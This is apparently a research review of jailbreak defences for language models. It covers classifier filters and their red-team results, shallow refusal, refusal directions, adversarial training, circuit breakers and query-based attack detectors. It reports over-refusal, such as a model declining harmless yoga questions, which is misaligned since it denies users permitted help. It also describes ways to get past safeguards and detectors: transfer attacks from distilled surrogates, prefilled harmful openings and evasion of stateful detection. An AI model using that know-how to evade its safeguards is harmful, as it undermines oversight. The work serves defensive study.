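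The much-cited fall in jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4% comes from an automated test of an updated system designed to block chemical weapons content. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and sent them to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the new classifiers. Many used well-known techniques, while others targeted classifier safeguards. Sharma and colleagues set aside 5,681 prompts that used techniques absent from the training data, and the guarded model refused more than 95% of them. Classifiers that relied on a prompt instead of training performed worse and cost more to run.

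This system was also much more practical. It increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, which is about 19 conversations and too few to be statistically significant. The increase was larger for users asking about chemistry. The system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. With the prototype's broader set of rules, the same improved method refused about 1.74% of real traffic. A provider that wants to cover more subjects should probably expect to wrongly refuse more requests.

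#### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a system of this newer kind for a week. Participants had to obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people took part, spending about 3,700 hours in total and holding more than 300,000 conversations. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants or teams had done so by the end. One used a universal jailbreak and another came close to one. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* records that the other two used several individual jailbreaks.

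Determined people still bypassed the classifiers within a week, even though the classifiers had reduced success on prepared prompts to 4.4%. But the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker could find out only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the challenge. Normally, it could investigate users who kept triggering them and retrain the classifiers on what it found.

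An attacker using a transfer jailbreak would start with much less information than the participants, who averaged nearly 900 conversations each and saw how the real filter responded in every one. A surrogate built from harmless answers gives an attacker none of this feedback. The attacker can get it by sending finished prompts to the provider, but the provider can then recognise each blocked prompt as a sign of misuse. However, a surrogate might produce kinds of prompts that these participants never tried, and no red-team test has measured how the classifiers would handle them.

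### The 2026 system

The exchange classifier that replaced this pair of filters also had to catch prompts that seemed harmless until the model began to answer. Cunningham and colleagues used the existing input classifier for this without special training, and it was effective. But the exchange classifier took 50% more compute than the old pair, because a larger model now had to check every answer.

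A two-stage cascade, with a lightweight classifier screening traffic for a stronger one, reduced the compute required. Since the first stage no longer refused anything, it could flag harmless traffic without inconveniencing users. It still accounted for about 77% of the system's compute because it ran on all traffic. The researchers then replaced it with a linear probe. In their example, using openly available Google models, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

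Training the probe raised a problem that the output classifier also has. The label applies to the whole exchange, but most harmful answers begin harmlessly, and a probe that learns to flag the harmless beginning will also flag innocent users who ask something similar. Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by giving more weight to the parts of the exchange that the probe scores as most harmful. They first averaged the raw scores over 16 tokens and then gave position t the weight

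w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ_k exp(z_k/τ)

where z_t is the averaged score and τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weights differ. If an exchange had only three positions, with scores of −2, 0 and 4, their weights would be about 0.2%, 1.8% and 98%. In a harmful exchange, training would therefore concentrate on the last position and largely ignore the harmless beginning. In a harmless one, the same rule penalises the probe most where it is most suspicious, which discourages false alarms.

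The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had never used for training. Used alone, it let through about 1.4% of attacks, almost matching a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The two together did better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. The final system combines them when the probe finds an exchange suspicious:

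final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges in a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025 to January 2026. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to compute when it guards Claude Opus 4. It also argues that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can influence a model's answer more easily than its internal activations. That may be true, but the separate test of the probe used recorded attacks from people trying to defeat other filters.

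#### Results of the red-team campaigns

Cunningham and colleagues compared the four designs by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt, because some systems faced far more testing than others. They define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that obtains at least half-detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Refusals on real traffic |
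|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with linear probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The apparent steady improvement in these rates rests on very few events. The final system had one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.0001 and 0.028 per thousand, a range that includes the old system's rate. Even if the final system were no better than the old one, a result this good or better would occur about 15% of the time. The evidence that exchange classifiers as a group are better than the old system is stronger. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, or 0.0081 per thousand. If they were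 no better than the old system, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

Other differences between the campaigns complicate the comparison. For the cascade and the final system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice questions with marking schemes, and raised the maximum reward to $35,000. These changes should have helped the attackers, so the newer systems may be better than their rates suggest. The time taken to find a vulnerability shows a less consistent trend. Four jailbreaks of the old system obtained at least half-detailed answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours, while the only one to do so against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Vulnerabilities in the cascade took an average of 33 hours to find, and the single vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours.

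Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% reported in 2025. But the old system as rebuilt for these tests refused only 0.073% of real traffic, and compared with that, the reduction was about a third. The final system also refused slightly more than the two intermediate designs. At 0.05%, the filter stops one request in 2,000, and if attacks are rare, most of the requests it stops will still be innocent.

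Nobody in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system, which had faced about 1,736 hours of testing by January 2026. Nobody in the programme found one for the cascade either, but Cunningham and colleagues note that expert red-teamers outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools. When a reward programme finds no universal jailbreak, that is therefore good evidence that the system resists the people the programme attracts, but weaker evidence that it resists a well-equipped specialist. Preparing a surrogate takes some technical skill, so a stealthy attacker may be more like the specialist.

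All these results concern weapons, where Anthropic has concentrated its effort. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's tests of leading models, that breaking safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The time needed to break some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, but the Institute's testers still broke every system. Davies attributed the gains to investment in safeguards, since more capable models were hardly any more resistant. Many of Mu and colleagues' requests would fall outside the classifiers' narrow subject, so a provider can't assume the same protection against them.

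### Why the answer matters more than the prompt

An attacker can give a prompt almost any form as long as the target model responds to it, but a useful answer must contain the harmful information in a form the attacker can understand. A classifier that recognises this information in the output can therefore catch an attack even if the prompt resembles nothing in its training data. This is especially useful against an attacker with a surrogate model, who can test thousands of prompts in private and send only the best.

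The first generation of classifiers provides some evidence for this. Sharma and colleagues found that input classifiers performed worse on unfamiliar jailbreak techniques than on familiar ones, while output classifiers performed better. They suggest that an unfamiliar prompt doesn't necessarily produce an unfamiliar answer, so the output classifier was still classifying the kind of text it was trained on. They also suggest that the unfamiliar attacks seemed more likely to weaken the model, and its clumsy answers may have looked more suspicious.

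Adding the input classifier to the prototype cut attack success from 14% to 2%, and then adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. This does not necessarily contradict the point above, because the researchers always added the input classifier first. Attacks that both classifiers would have caught therefore count towards the input classifier's reduction, and there is no figure for the output classifier alone. The prompts also came from people working against the live system, whereas a transfer attacker has had a chance to refine the prompt in private.

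Attackers can respond by making the model disguise its answer, but this tends to make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues used GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, to measure this effect for two attacks that had evaded the old classifiers. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the questions correctly, but it answered only 32.3% correctly under one attack and 49% under the other. Guessing among the four choices would score 25%, so the model lost about 85% of its advantage over guessing in the first case and about half in the second.

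For a novice who can't recognise a wrong instruction, such losses could make a successful jailbreak useless or even dangerous to follow. But a provider shouldn't depend on them, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that some disguises cause much smaller losses than others, and the researchers expect attackers to find disguises that reduce the losses further. Exchange classifiers are meant to detect disguises that only someone with the prompt could interpret, but neither attack used one. Some theoretical results also suggest that no filter can recognise every disguise.

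### Attacks on the filters themselves

An attacker could try to copy the filter as well as the model. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a model to imitate the safeguards of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3, and reported a rule-matching rate above 0.92 for less than $85. They started from 7,800 examples of jailbreaks and similar attacks, because an attacker can learn a filter's boundaries only by sending it something it might block. Copying a model through harmless questions avoids such requests, but copying its filter requires them, so the provider would again have flagged requests to investigate. Because the researchers saw only each system's final output, their copy may reflect the model's own refusals as much as any separate filter.

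*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers for most of them had reported attack success rates near zero. The fall from 86% to 4.4% was measured on a fixed set of prompts, so these results are a reason to give it less weight than the campaigns in which people could respond to the filter. For the same reason, a provider who tests a moderator only on old transfer jailbreaks will probably overestimate how well it works.

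The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026) reports the first known automated attack to produce universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. According to the paper, it is also the first known automated attack to do so against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 without starting from human-written attacks. The Institute doesn't say which generation of Anthropic's classifiers it tested. It used a simpler jailbreak to overcome the models' own refusals, which it found much easier than defeating the classifiers. This supports the view that moderation is now the harder obstacle, at least for the subjects that moderation covers.

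The search was extremely noisy, unlike the preparation of a stealthy transfer jailbreak. It took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system and 800,000 against OpenAI's, from accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. Repeated flags would probably have got an ordinary account banned long before the search finished. The Institute thinks better classifiers alone may not stop such an attack and recommends monitoring across requests as well. When a finished prompt arrives without a history of flagged requests, the provider can check only the prompt and the answer.

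## Training experiments on refusal

Anthropic's filters cover only a few dangerous subjects, so for most other harmful requests a provider relies largely on the model itself to refuse. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) describe two stages in which developers usually teach this. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, including refusals of harmful requests. For a request x and an example answer y, training minimises

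loss = −Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1})

where p is the probability the model gives to each token of the example after reading the request and the tokens before it. Preference optimisation then uses judgements about which of several answers is better. One version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, turns these judgements into a reward and trains the model on answers it writes itself. Another, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one without a separate reward.

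Meade and colleagues found that preference-trained models resisted transferred jailbreaks much better than models with supervised training alone. But *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) found the opposite in Tulu 3, an open model with a published version from each stage of its training. Two attacks failed to reach a 50% success rate against the supervised-only version within the computing budget. The versions after DPO and after a further round of reinforcement learning were easier to break. Preference training therefore doesn't guarantee robustness, and its effect probably depends on what the preferences reward.

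### Refusals that depend on the opening words

Qi and colleagues argue that both stages tend to produce shallow refusals, which depend on the first few tokens of the answer. They gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama 2 7B Chat, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they made the base model, which has no safety training, begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. With Gemma 7B, a base model from Google, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Text that opens with a refusal rarely goes on to give harmful information, so a model can appear safe after learning little more than to start its answers with a refusal.

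To check whether real safety training takes this shortcut, the researchers compared the probabilities that safety-trained models and their base models gave to each token of harmful answers. The probabilities differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less for the rest. This follows from how developers train models. People who write example answers don't start explaining how to commit a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the start of a harmful answer, so training can rarely penalise what would come next.

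Suppose a base model has a 50% chance of starting a harmful answer and a 90% chance of finishing one it has started, for a total probability of 45%. If training reduces the chance of starting to 0.1% and changes nothing else, the total falls to 0.09%, and the model does very well on a test with plainly worded requests. But a jailbreak that gets the model to start a harmful answer still has a 90% chance of success. Qi and colleagues found something similar when they supplied the beginning of a harmful answer. As the supplied text grew longer, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

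They then tried to make refusals deeper by training Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. If h is the harmful answer, r the refusal and k the number of harmful tokens before the break, the training minimised

0.2 × E[−log p(r | x, h_1 … h_k)] + 0.8 × E[−log p(y′ | x′)]

where E is the average over the examples. The second term uses the original model's answers y′ to harmless requests x′ and keeps the model's ordinary behaviour from changing. In half of the examples k was 0, an ordinary refusal, and in the rest it was a random number from 1 to 100.

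After this training, supplying the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer succeeded 4.5% of the time instead of 57.0%. An attack that searches for a nonsensical string succeeded on 19.0% of AdvBench requests instead of 65.6%, and on 18.4% of the researchers' own requests instead of 36.5%. The improvement was larger against supplied openings, which the new training examples imitate, than against the string attack. The quality of ordinary answers fell slightly. None of the attacks used a surrogate distilled from the target.

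*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested staged preference training. This method suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard DPO across the whole answer, and 2.7 times as strongly between tokens 20 and 100, where shallow training has usually lost its effect.

Models also seem able to detect harm long after the opening of an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into unfinished answers and read the model's activations there. Harmful and harmless answers became easier to tell apart as they grew longer, although the activations on the answer's own tokens gave a much weaker signal. Refusal is therefore probably shallow because training has not taught models to act on the harm they detect once an answer is under way, rather than because they fail to detect it.

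### One direction inside the model

The refusal direction that Ball and colleagues used to study transfer comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which examined 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, refusal depended largely on a single direction. Adding the direction made Gemma 7B decline to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that the information might be dangerous.

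Only someone with access to a model's internals can add or remove the direction, so the experiment doesn't describe an attack on a commercial model. It shows that refusal can depend on a very small part of what a model computes. But removing the direction did not always remove the refusals. The altered Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 22.6% of requests with its default system message, which contains safety guidelines, and 79.9% without it. Qwen 7B, whose default message is minimal, gave harmful answers to more than 70% with or without it. Arditi and colleagues doubt that the wording of the messages fully explains the difference.

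Later studies found that refusal is more complicated. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each, although all seem to share a core. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two studies from 2025. One found families of directions that control refusal, and the other found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. A jailbroken model may therefore still represent a request as harmful while answering it, which would explain why a provider can detect harm from the model's activations even when it fails to refuse.

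### Whether a common mechanism helps transfer

If most models refuse through their opening words and a few internal directions, a prompt that defeats this mechanism in a surrogate may also defeat it in the target. This is an inference, because Qi and colleagues and Arditi and colleagues looked for the mechanism in each model separately and did not test whether sharing it makes jailbreaks transfer. The best support comes from Ball and colleagues, who found that jailbreak strings transferred more often if they pushed activations further away from the refusal direction. The inference also fits Angell and colleagues' hypothesis that models with similar representations fail on the same prompts.

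But a shared refusal mechanism can't be enough for transfer. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in both Llama 2 Chat and Gemma, yet Meade and colleagues' strings hardly ever transferred to either. The same text may affect two models differently even if both have such a direction. Distillation could reduce that difference, which may be why it increases transfer. Without distillation, transfer can be weak even between models from the same developer. In *Risk Under Pressure*, strings prepared on Qwen2.5 0.5B worked on Qwen3 8B for about 6% of requests in one test set and about 15% in another.

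A surrogate trained only on the target's harmless answers has no examples of the target refusing. If the target has learnt to refuse halfway through an answer, the surrogate will probably not copy that behaviour, so the attacker cannot use it to practise getting past such refusals. That would make deeper refusal training especially useful against this attack, but the experiments above did not test this.

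### Adversarial training

Adversarial training looks for inputs that defeat the model and trains the model to handle them correctly. It began with image classifiers, where the usual objective is

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{‖δ‖≤ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here f_θ is the model with parameters θ, x is an image, y is its correct label and L is the penalty for a wrong answer. The inner part finds the change δ, no larger than ε, that increases the penalty most. The outer part adjusts θ to reduce that worst-case penalty.

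For a language model, x is a harmful request, y is a refusal, and the search is for added text rather than small changes to pixels. This search is slow. In a comparison by Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), R2D2, which trains against nonsensical strings, took 6,558 times as many passes through the model as ordinary refusal training.

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested a model trained with R2D2 alongside their own method, circuit breakers. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, for three versions of Mistral 7B.

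| Test | Refusal training only | Adversarial training | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly worded requests | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 |
| Nonsensical strings | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 |
| Rewording by another language model | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 |
| Prompts transferred from another model | 85.8 | 68.7 | 17.5 |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 |
| Quality of ordinary conversation (out of 10) | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 |

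Adversarial training worked very well against the kind of attack in its training data but poorly against fluent prompts, including transferred ones. An attacker with a surrogate can choose the kind of prompt, so the 68.7% is more relevant here than the 7.8%. The comparison is not clean because the adversarially trained version had previously had only supervised training, which may also explain some of the loss in conversational quality.

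#### Latent adversarial training

Sheshadri and colleagues moved the search inside the model. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, they split the model into a first part f, which turns a request into activations, and a second part g, which turns activations into an answer. For each harmful request x, with a refusal y and a harmful answer ỹ, an automated attacker looks for the small change δ to the activations that makes the harmful answer most likely:

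min_δ L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

The developer then trains the model to refuse despite that change:

min_θ Σ L(g_θ(f_θ(x) + δ), y)

One change to the activations may have the same effect as many different prompts, so the model can learn to resist jailbreaks that nobody has written yet. Changing activations directly also takes much less computation than searching for text, so the whole procedure needed nine times the computation of ordinary refusal training instead of several thousand times.

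The researchers tried latent adversarial training on Llama 3 8B, together with a similar method that alters the model's numerical representation of the input text. The success rate of attacks using nonsensical strings fell from 19.7% to 0.9%, and that of attacks supplying the start of an answer fell from 48.8% to 6.8%. Further refusal training alone reduced these rates to 3.9% and 13.5%, so much of the improvement came from simply training the model more. The researchers report no result for the similar method by itself, so it is unclear how much latent adversarial training contributed. The scores are also uncertain because the researchers estimate that, in some cases, most of the answers their automated judge counted as harmful may have been false positives.

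None of the six automated attacks used prompts transferred from a surrogate. The researchers also tested the model by hand and found it relatively hard to jailbreak, though some prompts worked.

#### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers make no attempt to predict the attack. They change the activations that lead to a harmful answer, so that the model produces something useless if it starts to write one. Zou and colleagues trained a copy of the model on harmful answers x_s and ordinary text x_r with the loss

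L = c_s × max(0, cos(h_new(x_s), h_old(x_s))) + c_r × ‖h_new(x_r) − h_old(x_r)‖

where h_old and h_new are the activations of the original model and the copy. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore pushes the activations for harmful text away from their original direction, and stops once they are at right angles. The second term keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were. During training, c_s falls from α to α/2 while c_r rises from 0 to α/2, so the model first learns to break off harmful answers and then increasingly to preserve everything else.

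On Llama 3 8B, the average attack success rate over ten tests fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, with almost no loss in general ability. In the one test that used prompts transferred from another model, the rate fell from 17.4% to 2.1%. This is the most direct evidence here that training can reduce transfer, but the attacker had not copied the target, and the original rate was already low.

The method has an advantage that Zou and colleagues did not examine. Because the second term preserves the model's behaviour on ordinary text, harmless answers should reveal almost nothing about the circuit breaker. A surrogate built from those answers would resemble the target as it was before the extra training, so the attacker would discover the defence only after sending finished prompts to the target.

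Circuit breakers did much worse in later tests. Zou and colleagues had reported a 9.6% success rate on Llama 3 8B for an attack that alters the numerical representation of the input. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reports a 100% success rate on models with circuit breakers after a few simple changes to such an attack. An attacker can't do this through a chat service, which accepts only text. But the models could still produce harmful answers, so the training had not removed that ability as thoroughly as the first tests suggested. Circuit breakers were also among the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested with adaptive attacks.

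### Reasoning about rules and judging the answer

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, published in December 2024, teaches a reasoning model the text of the company's safety rules and how to apply them before it answers. The model is first trained on examples whose reasoning refers to the relevant rules. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which a second model with access to the rules scores its answers. OpenAI reported that its o1 model resisted known jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests.

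Training a model to reason about its rules before answering may help against a surrogate if the provider keeps that reasoning hidden. An attacker who collects only final answers can copy the model's writing style but must guess how it applies the rules. A prompt might then jailbreak the surrogate but fail on the target. This benefit is still hypothetical, because OpenAI's published tests used known jailbreaks rather than prompts developed on a distilled copy.

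Safe-completions, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, replace the choice between answering and refusing with training on the safety of the answer. The reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety

OpenAI trained a model with a reward that multiplies each answer's helpfulness score by its safety score. In an invented example, a complete but dangerous answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A flat refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so its reward is 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so its reward is 0.5. The model therefore learns to give the general explanation. OpenAI found that this training made answers to ambiguous requests safer and more helpful than those of its earlier model o3, and that the remaining unsafe answers were less severe.

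A transfer jailbreak could therefore get an answer without the dangerous part. An attack success rate that counts every non-refusal as a success would miss this benefit. OpenAI did not test prompts from a distilled surrogate. The UK AI Security Institute later overcame GPT-5's own refusals more easily than its input classifier.

### More diverse safety data

Mu and colleagues recommend training models on a wider range of safety data, which they think could strengthen refusals across different categories of harm. They base this on how much transfer varied in their experiments. But those experiments changed the surrogate's starting model and training data while the target stayed the same, so they show that an attacker's choices affect transfer and only suggest that the provider's would too.

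Switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o mini was the closest thing to a change of target, and GPT-4o mini was much harder to jailbreak. This is consistent with the proposal, but the two models differ in many other ways, and OpenAI has not published enough about their training to attribute the improvement to more diverse data.

Other experiments suggest that the kind of diversity matters. Meade and colleagues tested a model whose supervised training included a few hundred safety examples. It gave harmful answers to only 2.1% of plainly worded requests, averaged over five test sets, but jailbreak strings easily overcame its refusals. More examples of ordinary refusals may therefore reduce harmful answers to plain requests without doing much against jailbreaks. Qi and colleagues had more success with only 256 examples, in which the refusal began at different points in the answer.

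The proposal is plausible but untested, because Mu and colleagues did not retrain any target model. To test it properly, researchers would need to train several versions of one open model on safety data of varying breadth, build a new surrogate from each version's harmless answers, and compare how often prompts transferred. Each version would also have to refuse about the same share of harmless requests, because otherwise a model that had only become more cautious would look more robust.

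### Robust models as surrogates

Two studies of image classifiers suggest that stronger training can also help attackers. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) gave 36 types of classifier both standard and adversarial training. They then used eight models as surrogates and 16 larger ones as targets, and altered 2,000 images using each surrogate. The table gives the share of altered images that the targets still classified correctly, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

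| Surrogate | Adversarially trained target | Standard target |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Standard | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Adversarial training protected the target fairly well against attacks from standard surrogates, but not against attacks from surrogates that were also adversarially trained. Awad and colleagues think that robust models rely on the meaningful parts of an image, such as an animal's head or legs, instead of fine texture. Many models use these parts, so an attack that disrupts them transfers widely. However, the test was severe because it allowed changes to each pixel eight times as large as those used in training.

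In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) tested nine attacks on 181 classifiers. Attackers generally did better when the surrogate and the target were both defended or both undefended. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the best attack from an undefended surrogate lowered the accuracy of defended targets by 4.61 percentage points, while the best attack from a defended surrogate lowered it by 17.19 points. The defended surrogate's level of robustness made little difference.

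Fenaux and colleagues also calculated what a defender loses by revealing whether a model is defended. They compared a game in which both sides choose in secret with one in which the attacker knows the defender's choice. These are the targets' error rates for one attack on ImageNet, a larger set of images:

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
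| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender always uses a defended model and the attacker knows it, the attacker picks a defended surrogate and the error rate is 36.41%. If both choose in secret, the defender does best to use an undefended model about 22% of the time, which makes the choice unpredictable and lowers the expected error rate to 36.07%. Revealing the choice therefore raises the error rate by 0.34 percentage points. It raised the error rate in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and image set, by at most 1.04 points.

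This drawback would hardly matter to the provider of a chat assistant. Secrecy helps only if the provider sometimes uses an undefended model, which no responsible provider would do, and everyone knows that commercial models have refusal training. A more serious concern is that an attacker could match the surrogate to the target. Distilling the target may give a partial match even if the attacker doesn't know how the provider trained it, although distilled copies don't reliably inherit refusals.

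Neither study tested language models, and making a classifier give any wrong label is much easier than getting a specific harmful answer from a chat assistant. The closest parallel in language models comes from Ball and colleagues, who found that attack strings prepared on the more strongly safety-trained of two models transferred better. They compared only two models, but the result gives developers who release robust open models a reason to check whether attacks prepared on those models also work on others.

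### Over-refusal and developers' figures

A model can resist every jailbreak by refusing every request, so a refusal rate means little without the share of harmless requests that the model also refuses. Sheshadri and colleagues measured that share using harmless requests written in the style of harmful ones. The original Llama 2 7B Chat answered 97.6% of them. Further refusal training reduced this to 93.6%, while the version with latent adversarial training answered 96.2%. Latent adversarial training therefore added about 14 wrong refusals per 1,000 requests, compared with 40 for further refusal training, so a stronger method does not have to refuse more harmless requests. Ordinary users would probably notice less of a difference, because few of their requests resemble harmful ones.

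The defence can also make the model less capable. Llama 3 with latent adversarial training scored 61.3% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 63.8% for the original. Zou and colleagues tried to limit over-refusal by preserving the model's activations on harmless requests that look harmful, as well as on other ordinary text.

OpenAI published a more recent refusal figure in *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of its preparations for releasing GPT-6 Astra. On the company's own set of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so the share that got past refusal fell by about four-fifths. OpenAI credits new training techniques, which it doesn't describe.

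The post doesn't give the number or type of jailbreaks, or OpenAI's method of choosing them. OpenAI also retests each model against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, so the set may consist largely of prompts that worked on Sol or older models. If so, Sol's low score is partly a result of the selection, and Astra's score measures how well old jailbreaks transfer to a new model. That is relevant here, but old jailbreaks are easier to defend against than prompts prepared on a copy of Astra.

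The figures also count single requests, but an attacker can send several prompts for the same goal, and Mu and colleagues sent three. If each prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past refusal, at least one of the three would get past it for 23% of goals, compared with 79% at Sol's rate. The real figures would probably be lower, because prompts for the same goal tend to succeed or fail together. A prompt that gets past refusal may also fail to produce a useful harmful answer, since OpenAI adds classifiers and monitoring.

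OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at Astra's release, states that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than Sol and refuses harmless ones less often, but gives no percentages for either. In *Path to Astra*, the company expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, including for people doing legitimate security work. Users of the complete system may therefore not experience the improvement in the model's own refusals.

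OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk. This limits over-refusal for everyone else, but it only works if the provider recognises the risk before the harmful request arrives. An attacker who has sent only harmless questions may well still get the more permissive treatment when they send the finished jailbreak prompt.

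## Laboratory studies of detecting or degrading a surrogate

A provider would depend less on refusal if it could recognise the harmless questions as the first stage of an attack, or return answers that trained a poor surrogate. Researchers have tried both, mostly to counter other attacks. Work on detection began with image classifiers.

### Detectors for image classifiers

Attackers copy image classifiers for much the same reason they copy chat assistants. They use the copy to find small changes to a picture that make the original misclassify it. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, proposed what they believed was the first general method for detecting such copying. It measures only how far apart one client's pictures are, regardless of what they show.

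For each new picture, the detector measures the distance to the nearest earlier picture that received the same label. An ordinary client's distances roughly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The copying attacks of the time began with a few real pictures and then generated artificial ones at controlled distances from them, so the distances bunched around certain values. Once it has more than 100 distances, the detector removes outliers and calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic,

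W = (Σ a_i x_(i))² / Σ (x_i − x̄)²

where x_(i) is the i-th smallest distance, x̄ is the average distance, and the constants a_i come from the values a normal distribution would produce. W lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means that the distances don't look normal. If W falls below a chosen threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

On a classifier of handwritten digits, a threshold of 0.96 caught three attacks after 120, 130 and 5,560 queries, with no false alarms. On a classifier of traffic signs, a threshold low enough to avoid false alarms missed one of the four attacks. A higher threshold caught it after 440 queries, but also raised many false alarms for clients who sent pictures of the same sign from decreasing distances, as the camera of an approaching car would.

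An attacker who knew the method could hide the pattern by adding dummy queries, but Juuti and colleagues estimated that this would take at least three to ten for every useful query. They also acknowledged that an attacker could avoid detection by spreading the queries over enough clients.

A more basic weakness of the method as a defence against surrogates of language models is that it assumes the attacker has few real pictures and must generate the rest. *D-ADD* (2025) explains that the test is insensitive to attackers who copy a classifier using natural pictures from an unrelated collection. Someone copying a language model can easily find thousands of natural questions.

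#### Near-duplicate queries

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) addresses attackers who search directly against the target instead of using a copy. Such a search sends many slightly different versions of one picture, so their detector stores each user's recent queries as short numerical codes, which change little if someone rotates or brightens the picture. It then averages the distance between a new query and the 50 most similar stored ones. If the average is too small, the provider closes the account.

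Two standard attacks always succeeded eventually. One needed 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 detections, and the other needed 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377. Both triggered one detection per 51 queries, which is about the maximum rate possible because the detector needs 50 stored queries for its comparison and starts over after each detection. Attackers who disguised their queries still triggered at least 100 detections on average, and would have lost an account each time.

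Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, made detection faster and extended it across accounts. Their system reduces samples of each picture to hashes, short strings from which nobody can reconstruct the original. Nearly identical pictures share many hashes, so the system can quickly compare a new query with recent ones. It detected most attacks within two to six queries, although they needed thousands to succeed. Attackers have since found ways around it. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) describes attacks that add random changes to their queries so that they look less alike. It proposes a detector that also examines how the model's output probabilities change over a sequence of queries.

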